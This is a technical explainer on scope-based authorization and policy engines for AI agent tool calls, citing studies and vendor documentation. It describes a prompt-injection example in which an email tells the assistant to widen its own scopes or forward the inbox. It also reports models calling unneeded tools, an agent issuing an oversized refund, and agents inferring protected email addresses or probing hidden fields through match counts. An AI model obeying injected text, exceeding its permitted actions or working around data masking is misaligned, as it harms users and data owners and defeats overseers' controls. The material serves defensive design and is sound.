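Android provides the most data, because every app has a manifest, a configuration file that lists the permissions it requests and requires. In *Developer mistakes in writing Android manifests*, Jha, Lee and Lee examined 13,483 apps downloaded in 2015 and found 59,547 errors in 11,110 of them. These errors involve everything from navigation to television banners, not just permissions. Developers commonly gave permissions the wrong prefix. For example, they wrote "android.permission" before INSTALL_SHORTCUT, which belongs to "com.android.launcher.permission".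 The resulting name is invalid, and the app gets a security exception when it runs. Jha and colleagues also cite earlier work that found apps requesting permissions that don't exist.

*Custom Permission Misconfigurations in Android*, by Li, Diao and Gao, examines the permissions that apps define themselves. Of 174,740 apps, 92,461 involved such permissions, and 29.02% of these broke at least one of ten configuration guidelines. The rate was 20.55% for apps from Google Play and 37.95% for apps from other markets. One of the two most common errors was protecting a component with a permission that the app had never declared. A misspelled name such as READ_CONACTS causes the same problem, but a declaration can be missing for other reasons, and Li and colleagues attribute many violations to third-party templates and guidelines that developers relied on.

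Many configuration errors are harmless. In *Detecting and Measuring Misconfigured Manifests in Android Apps*, Yang, Elsabagh and colleagues (2022) found security implications in only 13.80% of the misconfigured apps from Google Play, but that was still 84,117 apps.

Policies for cloud software also contain many errors that a validator can find. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 software projects that use one of three policy languages, including Cedar. Depending on the language, 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation. These figures cover every kind of error the validators detect, so the share due to unknown names could be much smaller.

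Mostofa and colleagues also had language models write policies for the same projects. The models received the grammar, examples of corrected errors and, for Cedar, the schema. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 887 Cedar statements, of which 880 were valid at the first attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 862, of which 816 were valid. This suggests that a model seldom writes an invalid policy when given the list of valid names, though the study didn't isolate the schema's effect.

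The repair experiment is a good argument for explicit errors. When a model received an invalid Cedar statement together with the validator's error message, it repaired all 16 test cases. When it received three valid policies from other projects instead of the message, it repaired none. An agent that helps configure its own tools would probably also do better if it received the message "unknown scope: mail.snd" than if the system silently dropped the misspelled scope from the list.

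Models sometimes invent names in cloud policies. *CloudFix* (2025), a study of automated repairs to AWS policies, reports that in some failed repairs a model replaced the actual account in a policy with a made-up one in the correct format. A closed list of actions wouldn't catch this, because the error concerns who may act.

### Correct spelling, wrong scope

A fixed list catches only names that aren't on it. If a developer writes files.read as the requirement for delete_file, every test passes, and any agent that can read files can delete them. The same problem arises when someone deliberately gives a tool a scope that fits it poorly.

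Designers can at least choose names so that a one-letter typo never turns one valid name into another. The closest names in the office assistant's vocabulary, mail.read and mail.send, differ in two letters, so a single wrong, missing or extra letter always produces an unknown name, which the software rejects. A vocabulary that contained both "file.read" and "files.read" would lose this protection. Even distinct names don't stop someone from picking the wrong entry from an editor's menu of suggestions.

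The results from Mostofa and colleagues show that valid policies are not always correct. After repair, at least 99% of the models' Cedar statements were valid. But when other models wrote test requests with expected answers, the policies matched those answers in only 82.0% to 86.5% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% of a sample of the expected answers across the three languages, so some of those answers were wrong, which probably explains part of the gap.

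### Keeping the list current

The tool server, the authorization server and the administration software may each have their own copy of the vocabulary. If the company adds mail.archive to the tool server's copy first, the new tool loads correctly, but the authorization server rejects the scope as unknown. This is annoying but safe, because no agent can use the tool until somebody updates the authorization server's copy.

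Removing a name is riskier if old rules still refer to it. According to Cedar's documentation, a schema change can invalidate policies that previously passed validation. Those policies may then cause errors, and Cedar skips any that do. If a skipped policy forbids something, the prohibition no longer applies, so developers should revalidate all existing policies whenever the schema changes. Old names also often remain in requests. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) finds deprecated permissions in released apps and explains that development tools don't force developers to remove them.

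A scope name can also stay on the list after the software stops enforcing it. Solace's *RBAC Reference*, the documentation for a product that runs AI agents, lists two such scopes, for sharing projects and prompts. Owners can share their projects without any scope, so an administrator who withholds project:_:share may wrongly believe that she has prevented sharing. Checking the name against the list would not catch this mistake, because the scope is correctly spelt and still in the catalogue.

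Solace's vocabulary is also partly open. Its scopes have three parts, as in agent:hr-bot:invoke, and the middle part can name an individual agent, so new valid names appear as the company adds agents. Checking the format would catch a missing part but not a misspelt agent. Scopes are also case-sensitive, so a grant for agent:orchestrator:invoke doesn't cover an agent called Orchestrator. Solace warns that some identity software converts names to lower case automatically. Because Solace has only lists of permissions and no deny rules, these errors lead to refusals.

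Somebody must also decide which names to add to the list. Connect2id suggests keeping the list as a file in a shared code repository, where colleagues review each proposed addition before accepting it. It also recommends a separate prefix for each service so that two teams don't choose the same name for different things. If reviews are slow, a developer who needs a scope today may settle for an existing one that roughly fits.

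### When several organizations are involved

A company can close its own vocabulary, but an agent often uses tools from many companies. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can publish scopes in a field called "scopes_supported", but this list isn't closed. It is meant to cover only basic functionality, and servers don't have to include every scope that they issue dynamically. The protocol requires clients to treat the scopes that a server demands for a request as authoritative for the current operation, and not to assume any particular relation between those scopes and the published list.

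A client that rejected every scope missing from scopes_supported would fail with servers that follow the specification but leave valid scopes out of that list. If a server requires mail.snd, the client can't tell whether the name is a typo or an unlisted scope. The authorization server can still reject the name, but only if its own vocabulary is closed and up to date. Keeping it that way is harder when different organizations run the authorization server and the tool server.

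Lodderstedt and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their structured requests. For types that several servers will share, they recommend names that begin with a web address the designer controls, so two organizations can't accidentally choose the same name. But their standard doesn't define how a server should describe its types to clients. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a 2026 draft that a working group has since taken over, aims to fill this gap.

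## How does the subset check work?

Software can run the subset check, R ⊆ G, by removing the agent's granted scopes, G, from the tool's required scopes, R. The remainder, R \ G, is the set of missing scopes, and the call passes if it is empty.

```
function check(tool_name, G):
    tool = registry.find(tool_name)
    if tool does not exist:
        refuse("unknown tool")
    if tool has no declared R:
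        refuse("no scope declaration")
    missing = R \ G
    if missing is not empty:
        refuse("insufficient_scope", missing)
    continue to the policy engine
```

The function looks for the tool first because a language model wrote the name, and the model may have misspelled it or found the name of an internal tool on a web page. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a gate that refuses unlisted tools for this reason. The gate also refuses a call if the check itself causes an error.

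The office assistant still holds G = {mail.read, calendar.read, calendar.write}. For list_messages and book_from_email, the subtraction leaves nothing, so both pass. It leaves {mail.send} for send_message and {files.delete} for delete_file, so the function refuses both.

If an administrator removed calendar.write from G, book_from_email would fail with calendar.write as the missing scope, because it requires two scopes and G would contain only one of them.

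One missing scope is enough to refuse a call, but the function finds every missing scope. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server put all the scopes an operation needs into a single error. Otherwise the client may obtain one scope, try again, and only then learn that it needs another. GitHub's response headers list the scopes a token has and the scopes the action checks for, so a developer can repeat the comparison by hand. In GitHub's example, the token has "repo" and "user", and the action checks for "user".

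### Why the result is predictable, and what it costs

The result depends only on R and G, so the same two sets always give the same answer.

*MasDrift* (2026) describes a different check, in which a language model compares a call's arguments with a written scope and returns "match", "uncertain" or "mismatch". It can catch a message sent to the wrong recipient, which the subset check can't. But the model's output may change with the wording of the arguments, and it can't be worked out in advance from two short lists, as the subset check's result can.

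The subset check also takes little computation. If the software stores G as a hash set, a structure that finds a member without searching the whole collection, the check needs about one lookup for each scope in R, and the size of G hardly affects how long it takes.

A closed vocabulary allows an even faster method, because each scope can have its own bit in a number. Suppose the bits stand, from left to right, for files.delete, files.read, calendar.write, calendar.read, mail.send and mail.read:

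| | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| G | 001101 |
| NOT G | 110010 |
| R for book_from_email | 001001 |
| R AND NOT G | 000000 (nothing missing) |
| R for send_message | 000010 |
| R AND NOT G | 000010 (mail.send missing) |

A 64-bit processor can check up to 64 scopes this way in a couple of instructions. But if the company retires files.read and gives its bit to a new scope, every old grant of files.read becomes a grant of the new scope. For most agents the time saved isn't worth that risk, since the model takes far longer to write a call than the server takes to look up a few strings.

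Some libraries write the check as a comparison. According to *oxide-auth 0.6.1* on Docs.rs, this OAuth library for Rust allows access if the resource's scope is "<=" the token's scope. This notation can lead to mistakes because, with numbers, R > G must be true whenever R ≤ G is false, but this doesn't hold for sets. For delete_file, both comparisons are false because R and G have no members in common. The safe form is therefore "refuse unless R ≤ G", since "refuse if R > G" would let the assistant delete files.

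### Tools that require nothing

A tool with R = ∅ passes for every agent, because ∅ is a subset of every set. This is right for a tool that tells the time but wrong for one whose developer forgot to fill in the list.

The pseudocode refuses a tool with no declaration, but it doesn't distinguish a deliberately empty list from one left empty by mistake. When the server registers a tool, it can reject an empty list unless the developer has also marked the tool as public. A list left empty by mistake then causes an error before any agent can call the tool.

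Solace Agent Mesh deliberately leaves most of its built-in tools without scopes. It checks whether the user may invoke the agent, and that permission covers every tool configured on it. The exceptions include the tools for sending notifications and querying the monitoring service Datadog, which require scopes because they have outside effects or use the server's own credentials. Custom tools can declare required scopes, but a developer who adds a dangerous tool without declaring any opens it to everyone who may invoke the agent.

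An empty G can also be misleading. pkg.go.dev's *scopes* (2026), the documentation for part of GitHub's MCP server, describes a function that fetches a token's scopes from GitHub. The function returns an empty list if the token has no scopes, but also if it is one of the newer fine-grained tokens, for which GitHub doesn't send a list. A program that treated both cases as G = ∅ would reject fine-grained tokens that have ample permissions.

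### Comparing names instead of text

A token usually carries its scopes as a single string, such as "mail.read calendar.write". The software must split the string into names before comparing them. The 2012 OAuth standard called the value a list of space-delimited strings. Barclay (2021), in *RFC Errata*, reported this wording as confusing, and the correction calls it a space-delimited list of strings.

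Searching the unsplit text can let the wrong caller in. GitHub's "public_repo" scope covers only public repositories, while "repo" also covers private ones. If a tool requires "repo" and the token contains "public_repo gist", a text search finds "repo" inside "public_repo" and the call passes. The names "user" and "read:user" have the same problem. None of the office assistant's six scope names contains another, but adding a new name could create an overlap.

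Comparing the two scope strings as wholes can wrongly reject a request, because the order of scopes doesn't matter. According to GitLab's *Add test for sending scope in wrong order*, last edited in 2020, a participant in UK open banking reported that some banks accepted "openid accounts" but rejected "accounts openid", or the other way round.

The separator can vary too. OAuth uses spaces, but GitHub's header uses commas. Splitting "repo, user" at the space gives "repo," with a comma attached, which matches no scope.

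### Where R and G come from

The subset check is only as trustworthy as its two inputs, so neither may come from the model. R must come from the server's own registry, and G from a token the server has verified.

Suppose Dana's email contains an instruction to add the argument "scopes: files.delete" to the assistant's next call. The model may well follow it. If the server added those scopes to G, anyone who could put text in the model's input could choose the assistant's permissions. For its experiments, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) therefore fixed the permitted actions and resources for each task in advance, and the model could not write or expand them.

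The token itself needs protection against changes. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2025), a draft successor to OAuth 2.0, requires integrity protection, such as a digital signature, for any token that contains its own authorization data. If the token is only a reference to data stored elsewhere, an attacker must not be able to guess it.

Even if the signature is valid, the server must confirm that the token is meant for it before running the subset check, because the meaning of the strings in G depends on the server. Another company's server may also use the name "files.read" for different files, and a token for that server would otherwise pass the check here.

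A stolen token produces the same G as a legitimate one, so the subset check can't detect theft. One defence is to bind the token to a secret key and require the caller to prove it has the key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* tested such a mechanism on eight cases, including a stolen token without its key and a replayed proof, and the mechanism handled all eight correctly.

The required scopes, R, may depend on the model's arguments, as MCP allows. For example, send_message might require only mail.send for plain text but also files.read for an attachment. The server's code, not the model, must then derive R from the same arguments that the tool will run with.

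### Hiding tools the agent can't use

Some servers check scopes twice. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* explains that when the company's MCP server starts, it compares each tool's required scope with the token and removes the tools that the token doesn't cover, so the model never sees them. If the agent later attempts an action without the required scope, the server refuses it with an error.

GitHub (2026) introduced similar filtering for its MCP server in January. It works with classic personal access tokens, whose scopes the server can detect.

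Hiding a tool saves the model from proposing calls that would fail, but it doesn't replace the check at call time, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list, and an agent can lose a scope after the server has started. Hiding also makes some faults harder to find. If an administrator forgets to grant mail.send, the assistant may tell the user that it can't send mail, and there will be no error showing which scope is missing.

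### When any one of several scopes is enough

The basic check requires every scope in R, but real services often accept alternatives. Google publishes a list of scopes for each method of its APIs, and any one of them is enough. For example, either analytics.readonly or analytics.edit is enough to list the account summaries in Google Analytics. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that 46% of the methods with any scopes had more than one.

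With two alternatives, the test becomes:

R₁ ⊆ G or R₂ ⊆ G

Each alternative can contain several scopes. In the Analytics example, R₁ = {analytics.readonly} and R₂ = {analytics.edit}. A token with only one of these scopes passes, but it would fail if the software put both in a single required set.

Treating joint requirements ("all of these") as alternatives ("any of these") is dangerous because an agent with only one of the required scopes can then make the call. For example, an agent with only mail.read could use book_from_email to write to the calendar. The reverse mistake blocks legitimate calls, and an administrator may respond by granting every scope on the list.

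A function in GitHub's MCP server puts all the accepted scopes for a tool into one list and returns "true" if the token has any of them. According to the code comments, the result determines whether the tool is visible. If a tool needs two scopes and the token has only one, the worst outcome is that the model sees a tool it can't use. Using the same function to authorize calls would be a serious mistake.

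An alternative with no scopes admits everyone, because ∅ ⊆ G, but a list with no alternatives admits nobody, because there is no alternative to satisfy. GitHub's function has a separate rule that always allows the tool when the list is empty.

Alternatives also make error messages harder to write. If a token has neither Analytics scope, the error could name either one as missing. Naming analytics.edit would lead the client to request permission to make changes when it only needs to read a list.

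### When a broad scope includes narrower ones

GitHub's "repo" scope allows everything that "public_repo" allows. But the names are different strings, so {public_repo} ⊆ {repo} is false and the basic check refuses the call. MCP requires servers to account for such hierarchies when deciding whether a token is sufficient.

The usual solution is to expand G first. Let G⁺ be G together with every scope that its members imply. The test is then R ⊆ G⁺. GitHub's code for its MCP server contains this table:

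| Scope | Scopes it implies |
| --- | --- |
| repo | public_repo, security_events |
| admin:org | write:org, read:org |
| write:org | read:org |
| project | read:project |
| write:packages | read:packages |
| user | read:user, user:email |

A token with admin:org therefore has G⁺ = {admin:org, write:org, read:org}, and a tool that requires read:org passes.

The function that expands a token's scopes looks up each one in the table only once, without looking up the scopes it finds there. This is enough because the table lists read:org directly under admin:org as well as under write:org. If each row listed only the next level down, the function would have to repeat the lookup until it found no new scopes.

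Software needs an explicit table because scope names don't reliably show what they include. The name "repo" doesn't suggest that it includes security_events. In the office assistant's vocabulary, calendar.write doesn't imply calendar.read, although a developer might assume it does. The company could change this, but then every agent that can add meetings could also read everyone's appointments in the calendars it can reach. Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions should look at G⁺, since G alone may show a single harmless-looking name.

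### Wildcards in Solace's scope names

A wildcard is a symbol that stands for any value, so one grant can cover many scopes. Solace's scope names have the form category:resource:verb, as in agent:hr-bot:invoke. The resource can be:

- the identifier of one particular thing, such as hr-bot
- an asterisk, for any instance or for the whole collection
- an underscore, for the whole collection when there is no instance to name, as when somebody creates a new agent

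Solace compares the category, resource and verb separately, and a grant covers a required scope only if all three match. In a grant, an asterisk can stand for any of these parts. An underscore in the resource position means the same as an asterisk there.

| Granted | Required | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agent:hr-bot:invoke | agent:hr-bot:invoke | Yes |
| agent:\*:invoke | agent:hr-bot:invoke | Yes |
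| agent:\*:invoke | workflow:\<id\>:invoke | No, the category differs |
| agent_builder:\*:\* | agent_builder:_:create | Yes |
| \*:\*:\* | Any scope | Yes |

A grant must have all three parts, so "agent_builder:\*" isn't valid. The one exception is a single asterisk, which means the same as \*:\*:\* and makes its holder a super administrator.

A call passes if each scope in R has a grant that covers it. This gives the same result as expanding every wildcard into all the names it matches and then running the ordinary subset check. If the software expands wildcards when the administrator saves the grant, the agent gets only the names that exist at that time. If it expands them at each call, as Solace's matching does in effect, the agent also gets names added later.

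Suppose a company has three harmless agents and gives its office assistant the scope `agent:*:invoke`. A year later, another team installs an agent that pays salaries. The assistant can invoke it immediately, though nobody has changed the assistant's permissions or asked whether it should have access. Solace's default account for unattended work holds `agent:*:invoke` and `workflow:*:invoke`, so anything configured to run under that account gains access to new agents in the same way.

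Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, the access control manual for a system that runs software across many machines, warns that a wildcard automatically covers new types of resource and new actions. It recommends naming specific resources and actions instead.

Avoiding wildcards doesn't remove the problem entirely. The scope agent:hr-bot:invoke names a single agent, but it covers every tool configured on hr-bot that doesn't require its own scope. Adding such a tool to hr-bot therefore gives everyone with that scope access to it. Workflows in Solace behave similarly, because Solace checks the caller's scope once, then lets the workflow call other agents without rechecking the caller at each step.

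### What a change to R or G can do

A permitted call stays permitted when a scope is added to G, because G still contains every member of R. A refused call likewise stays refused when a scope is added to R, because G still lacks whatever was missing before. This property, called monotonicity, also holds for hierarchies and wildcards, since adding a scope to G never shrinks its expansion.

A reviewer can therefore tell from the kind of change which mistakes to look for:

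| Change | Can it permit more calls? | Can it refuse more calls? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a scope to G | Yes | No |
| Remove a scope from G | No | Yes |
| Add a scope to R | No | Yes |
| Remove a scope from R | Yes | No |
| Add an alternative to R | Yes | No |
| Let one scope imply another | Yes | No |

For example, adding mail.send to the assistant's G permits send_message and doesn't affect the other three tools. Nobody has to check whether the new scope interferes with an old one.

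Monotonicity also reduces the number of tests needed. Six scopes allow 64 different granted sets, so four tools produce 256 possible decisions. But book_from_email needs only three tests. It should pass with exactly mail.read and calendar.write, fail with all six scopes except mail.read, and fail with all six except calendar.write. If it does, then every set containing both required scopes must pass, and every set missing either one must fail. The other three tools need two tests each, for a total of nine.

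These shortcuts don't work if the code treats an empty list as unlimited. Kubernetes rules can only grant permissions, not deny them. But one field in a rule restricts access to named resources, and leaving it empty allows access to all of them, so adding the first name removes access to all the others.

A scope can also break the pattern if it restricts access instead of adding to it. In 2010, Dick Hardt objected to the statement in the draft OAuth standard that each scope adds a further range of access, writing in the IETF's *semantics of scope parameter* that it was "adding semantics that may not be true". The statement stayed in the 2012 standard and in the 2025 draft of OAuth 2.1, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) were still revising this October.

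His concern is reasonable, because a server can give a scope any meaning. Suppose the company invented a scope called mail.internal_only, which made the mail service reject messages to outsiders. Adding it to G wouldn't change the result of any subset check, but the assistant could no longer write to customers. A reviewer who relied on the table above would miss this. The company should put the limit in a policy rule and restrict its vocabulary to scopes that only add access.

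## Why check scopes before the policy engine, and what is left for the engine?

The subset check determines whether an agent may use a tool at all. Only the policy engine examines the details that make a particular use acceptable or not, such as the recipient, the amount, the time and the agent's earlier calls.

Suppose an administrator has given the office assistant the mail.send scope. The company has three rules for outgoing mail: recipients must work for the company, messages may go out only between 7:00 and 19:00, and the assistant may send at most 20 a day.

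| Proposed call to send_message | Subset check | Policy engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To Dana, a colleague, at 10:00 | Passes | Allows it |
| The same text to a stranger at 10:00 | Passes | Refuses: recipient |
| To Dana at 3:00 | Passes | Refuses: time |
| To Dana at 16:00, after 20 earlier messages that day | Passes | Refuses: history |

The subset check treats these calls the same, because R = {mail.send} for all of them. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives a more expensive example. A support agent should issue only small goodwill refunds, but the only billing scope available is billing:write. The agent refunds a $10,000 order in full when someone asks, because the scope covers refunds of any size.

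If scope names included the limits, mail.send would become 24 scopes to cover three groups of recipients, two periods of the day and four daily limits. Auth0 expects this kind of scope explosion and recommends keeping the amount in a policy. A scope name also can't record how many messages the assistant has already sent today.

### Why the order can't change the outcome

The tool runs only if the call passes the subset check and the policy engine allows it, so the order of the two checks doesn't change which calls go through.

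This holds as long as both tests always return an answer, work from the same data and change nothing. An engine that updates a counter can break it. Suppose the engine limits attempts rather than sent messages, and the assistant doesn't have mail.send yet. If the engine runs first, 20 failed attempts in the morning use up the day's allowance, and the engine refuses the next message even after the administrator grants the scope at noon. If the subset check runs first, it rejects those attempts before the engine counts them.

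Asking a person for approval is a side effect too. If the policy engine runs first, it might ask the user to approve a message that the server will then refuse for lack of a scope.

### What the order does change

Running the cheap test first saves work. Let c_S and c_P be the costs of the subset check and the engine, s the share of calls that pass the subset check, and p the share that the engine would allow. The average cost of a call is:

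- Scopes first: c_S + s · c_P
- Engine first: c_P + p · c_S

If the subset check takes 0.01 milliseconds, the engine takes 5, s is 80% and p is 90%, the average is 4.01 milliseconds with the subset check first and about 5.01 with the engine first. No user would notice the difference, but the order matters more if the engine is a remote service that charges for each request.

The order of the checks also affects what the log records. Suppose Dana's email tells an assistant without mail.send to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the scope check runs first, the log records a missing scope, which looks like an administrator's oversight, and somebody may "fix" it by granting mail.send. If the engine runs first, the log records an attempt to write to an outsider, which is a better clue that something is wrong. A company that wants both reasons in the log can run both checks on every call,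 but then it can't skip the second check when the first one fails.

The order also matters when the engine is down or misconfigured:

| State of the engine | Scopes first | Engine first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down, fails closed | The server refuses every call, and names the missing scope where there is one | The server refuses every call because of the engine error |
| Down, fails open | Calls with the right scopes run without rules | The same, if the subset check still runs |
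| Allows everything by mistake | Calls with the right scopes run without rules | The same |

The subset check may not run if the policy engine comes first. Suppose both checks sit in one block of code whose error handler lets the call through. If the engine crashes, the server skips the subset check, and the assistant can delete files. If the subset check comes first, the server refuses that call before it reaches the engine.

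### The ceiling in codefly

codefly, software whose plugins offer tools to people, services and AI agents, builds this order into a component called CeilingPDP. Each plugin comes with a manifest, a file that declares which actions it may perform on which resources. The user reviews the manifest when she installs the plugin. On every tool call, CeilingPDP first looks for the action in the manifest. If the action isn't there, CeilingPDP refuses the call and never consults the main engine, which checks the caller's current roles.

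The documentation gives two reasons for checking scopes first. It avoids a network request for actions the plugin could never perform, and anyone reading the log can tell which layer refused, because only the scope check writes "manifest-ceiling".

An administrator can change a role at any time, but a plugin's manifest stays the same until somebody reinstalls the plugin. If an administrator gives a role too much authority by mistake, the plugin still can't go beyond its manifest. The manifest check differs slightly from the subset check because a manifest limits the plugin that offers the tools, while G belongs to the agent that calls them. The manifest and G are both short lists that local code can check without knowing the call's arguments.

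By default, however, a plugin with an empty manifest has no ceiling, and all its actions go to the main engine. codefly chose this default so that older plugins would keep working, and it tells operators to change the setting once every plugin has a manifest. Until then, plugins that nobody has reviewed have no ceiling.

The main engine fails closed if it can't reach the service that stores the roles. It also caches recent permissions, so a permission may keep working briefly after an administrator revokes it. In an emergency, operators can bypass the decision engine by setting a written justification, and codefly then logs a warning for every call.

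### Cedar rules at the moment of a tool call

Strands Agents is a toolkit for building agents in Python and TypeScript. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a component that evaluates rules in the Cedar language before each tool call. It translates the call as follows:

| In Cedar | In the tool call |
| --- | --- |
| Principal | The user's identity |
| Action | The name of the tool |
| Resource | Always the same placeholder |
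| Input | The tool's arguments |
| Session | The hour, the number of calls so far, and details such as the user's role |

Since the resource is only a placeholder, a rule about a particular mailbox or recipient has to check the arguments. The office assistant's other rules are easy to express, but also easy to get slightly wrong. The hour is in Coordinated Universal Time, so "between 7 and 19" covers different local hours in Tokyo. In the documentation's example, the condition "call_count < 5" permits four messages and refuses the fifth. Only successful calls increase the count, so unsuccessful attempts don't use up the allowance.

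Strands Agents refuses a call if no rule permits it or if the Cedar engine hits an error. But the developer also writes small functions that look up the user's identity and role, and decides what happens when one of them fails. The default is to raise an error, but the developer can instead choose "deny" or "proceed". Because "proceed" lets the call through, a server that uses it has a greater need for an earlier scope check.

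Amazon Bedrock AgentCore puts the rules in a gateway, a separate service between agents and tools. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, the gateway first handles OAuth, including which client programs may connect, and then evaluates Cedar rules for every request before the tool runs. One example rule lets clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients, a limit that a scope such as "reschedule appointments" couldn't express.

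AgentCore also has a mode that only logs decisions, which AWS recommends for testing rules on real traffic before enforcing them. If an administrator forgets to switch modes afterwards, the engine allows every request, including those it logs as refused.

### Could one engine do both jobs?

AgentCore's rules can read the scopes in a token, so an administrator could write the subset check in Cedar and drop the separate step. Auth0 describes a similar combination in OpenFGA, an open-source authorization engine. In its example, a stored record allows a support agent to refund a particular order up to $50. If the agent attempts a $75 refund, a single check looks up the record, compares the amounts and refuses. If the request also contains a limit, the stored one takes precedence, so the agent can't raise its own limit.

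A single policy engine with correct rules would reach the same decisions as a scope check followed by an engine, and there would be only one set of rules to maintain and one log to read. With two stages, a tool's required scopes can stop matching the policy, and an employee whose call fails may have to ask two teams why.

A separate scope check protects against mistakes in the policy rules. Suppose one Cedar rule permits send_message if the token contains mail.send, and somebody later adds a rule that lets administrators use every tool, much like one in the Strands Agents documentation. Either rule is enough to permit the call, so an administrator's assistant can now send mail without mail.send. If the server had already compared R with G, no rule in the engine could have this effect.

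A forbid rule would be safer, but Cedar would skip it if it caused an error, for instance because a token has no field for scopes. Strands Agents refuses the call after such an error, but a program that uses Cedar directly has to handle the error itself.

A company could also generate a forbid rule from each tool's required scopes and test that no rule is missing, which would give most of the same protection. But the separate check is only a few lines of code, it doesn't depend on the engine, and a reviewer can work out its result from two lists. For most systems, these advantages probably justify the small amount of duplication.

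### Is it enough to tell the model its limits?

AWS considers limits written into the model's instructions insufficient on their own, although they would be simpler than either test. Its reason is that adversarial wording or injected instructions can manipulate a prompt. Models also exceed their limits when nobody is attacking them.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. For every request, the benchmark defines the smallest set of tools that a literal reading requires. For example, "Check my balance" requires one call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. They called almost no unnecessary tools when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times the necessary number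 when it was vague.

The researchers then put a list of permitted tools into the prompt. With an exact list, the ratio fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the necessary tools. But when the list contained extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. So listing the permitted tools in the prompt worked only when somebody already knew exactly which tools the request needed. Anyone with such a list could enforce it in code, which wouldn't depend on the model following the prompt.

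Asking the models to justify each call slightly worsened the ratio on moderate and vague requests, from 2.28 to 2.42. Asking them to remove unnecessary calls before running any lowered it to 1.74. Doing both lowered it to 1.68, but the models then called 89% of the necessary tools, down from 94%.

The literal standard is strict. People who rated 340 of the extra calls found 71.2% unwanted, 11.8% wanted and the rest neutral. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test any enforcement outside the model, so their results show that prompts are weak but not how well such enforcement would work.

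### An owner's maximum that agents can only narrow

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work for Redpanda, which makes the production version of the system they tested, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, sits between the agent and the service behind a tool. It can permit a call, refuse it or hold it until a person decides. It can also narrow a request before the service receives it, and remove records, fields or passages of text from the answer before the model reads it.

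Two policies apply. The owner of the data writes one that sets the maximum for every agent, and a second policy can narrow this for a single agent. Suppose the owner lets agents list the issues in a project tracker and see the fields F_S. The agent's policy adds the condition t, "only my team's issues", a limit of 100 records and the fields F_A. For a query q that asks for n records, the combined result is:

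- Query: q ∧ t
- Number of records: min(n, 100)
- Fields: F_S ∩ F_A

Adding a condition, taking a minimum and intersecting two lists can only shrink the result, so an agent's policy can't exceed the owner's maximum. A new permit rule in the owner's policy can still raise that maximum. The order of the rules doesn't affect these three operations, so the argument about S ∧ P also applies to decisions that are more than yes or no. Order does matter for find-and-replace rules for text, so the system always runs them in the same order.

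The researchers built simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking issues and support requests, and wrote 71 tasks. They ran 17 combinations of model and safeguards three times on each task, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, they gave four models six written rules for handling data and tested each model with the rules alone and with the enforcement system also active.

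They measured three main outcomes:

- A **trace failure** means that protected data reached the model, that an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or that a forbidden change took effect. The researchers read this from the logs.
- **Task fulfilment** means that the agent did what the request asked, even if the policy should have prevented it. A language model judged this.
- **Safe and useful completion** means that the agent finished permitted work without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact in other words. This combines the logs with the model's judgement.

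| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilment | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

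The written rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but hardly affected what the agents read or changed, so data that had reached the model could still end up in a later tool call.

The percentages count every trial equally, but some tasks are variations of the same scenario, and the largest such group contains 12 tasks. When each scenario is given equal weight instead, enforcement reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With a second judging model, the rise in completion was 19.1 points.

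Task fulfilment fell by 18.2 points partly because the policy was meant to stop some of the tasks. Agents fulfilled none of the ten tasks the policy refused or the two it held for approval. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the system altered the exchange, and 90.0% of the five in which it did not. Five tasks are too few to show how often the system would interfere with ordinary work.

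A policy engine that can only allow or refuse calls can't protect a secret inside a record that the agent has a good reason to open. In a further experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, rules that could only refuse calls, narrow queries and filter records kept 46.7% of trials free of trace failures. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking certain changes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in free text raised it to 100%.

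In 1,065 trials with full enforcement, four final answers still contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual email format. In another trial, an agent filtered records by the hidden email field and read the match counts, which the system did not hide. The agent found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The logs recorded no trace failure in that trial, although one of the judging models noticed that the agent had revealed a protected fact.

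A fault in the simulation also affected 116 trials in the main comparison by widening filters or losing the sort order. Without those trials, the reduction in trace failures is 40.5 points instead of 41.2. A bigger limitation is that Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified prototype on invented data. They didn't test resuming a call after approval, or rules about totals and earlier events, so the study provides no evidence for a rule such as "at most 20 messages a day".

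### When a call obeys every rule but doesn't match the task

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Dana a report, but the assistant sends it to Eli, another colleague. The assistant holds the mail.send scope, Eli works for the company, and it's 10:00. The scope check and the policy engine both allow the call, because neither compares it with the user's request.

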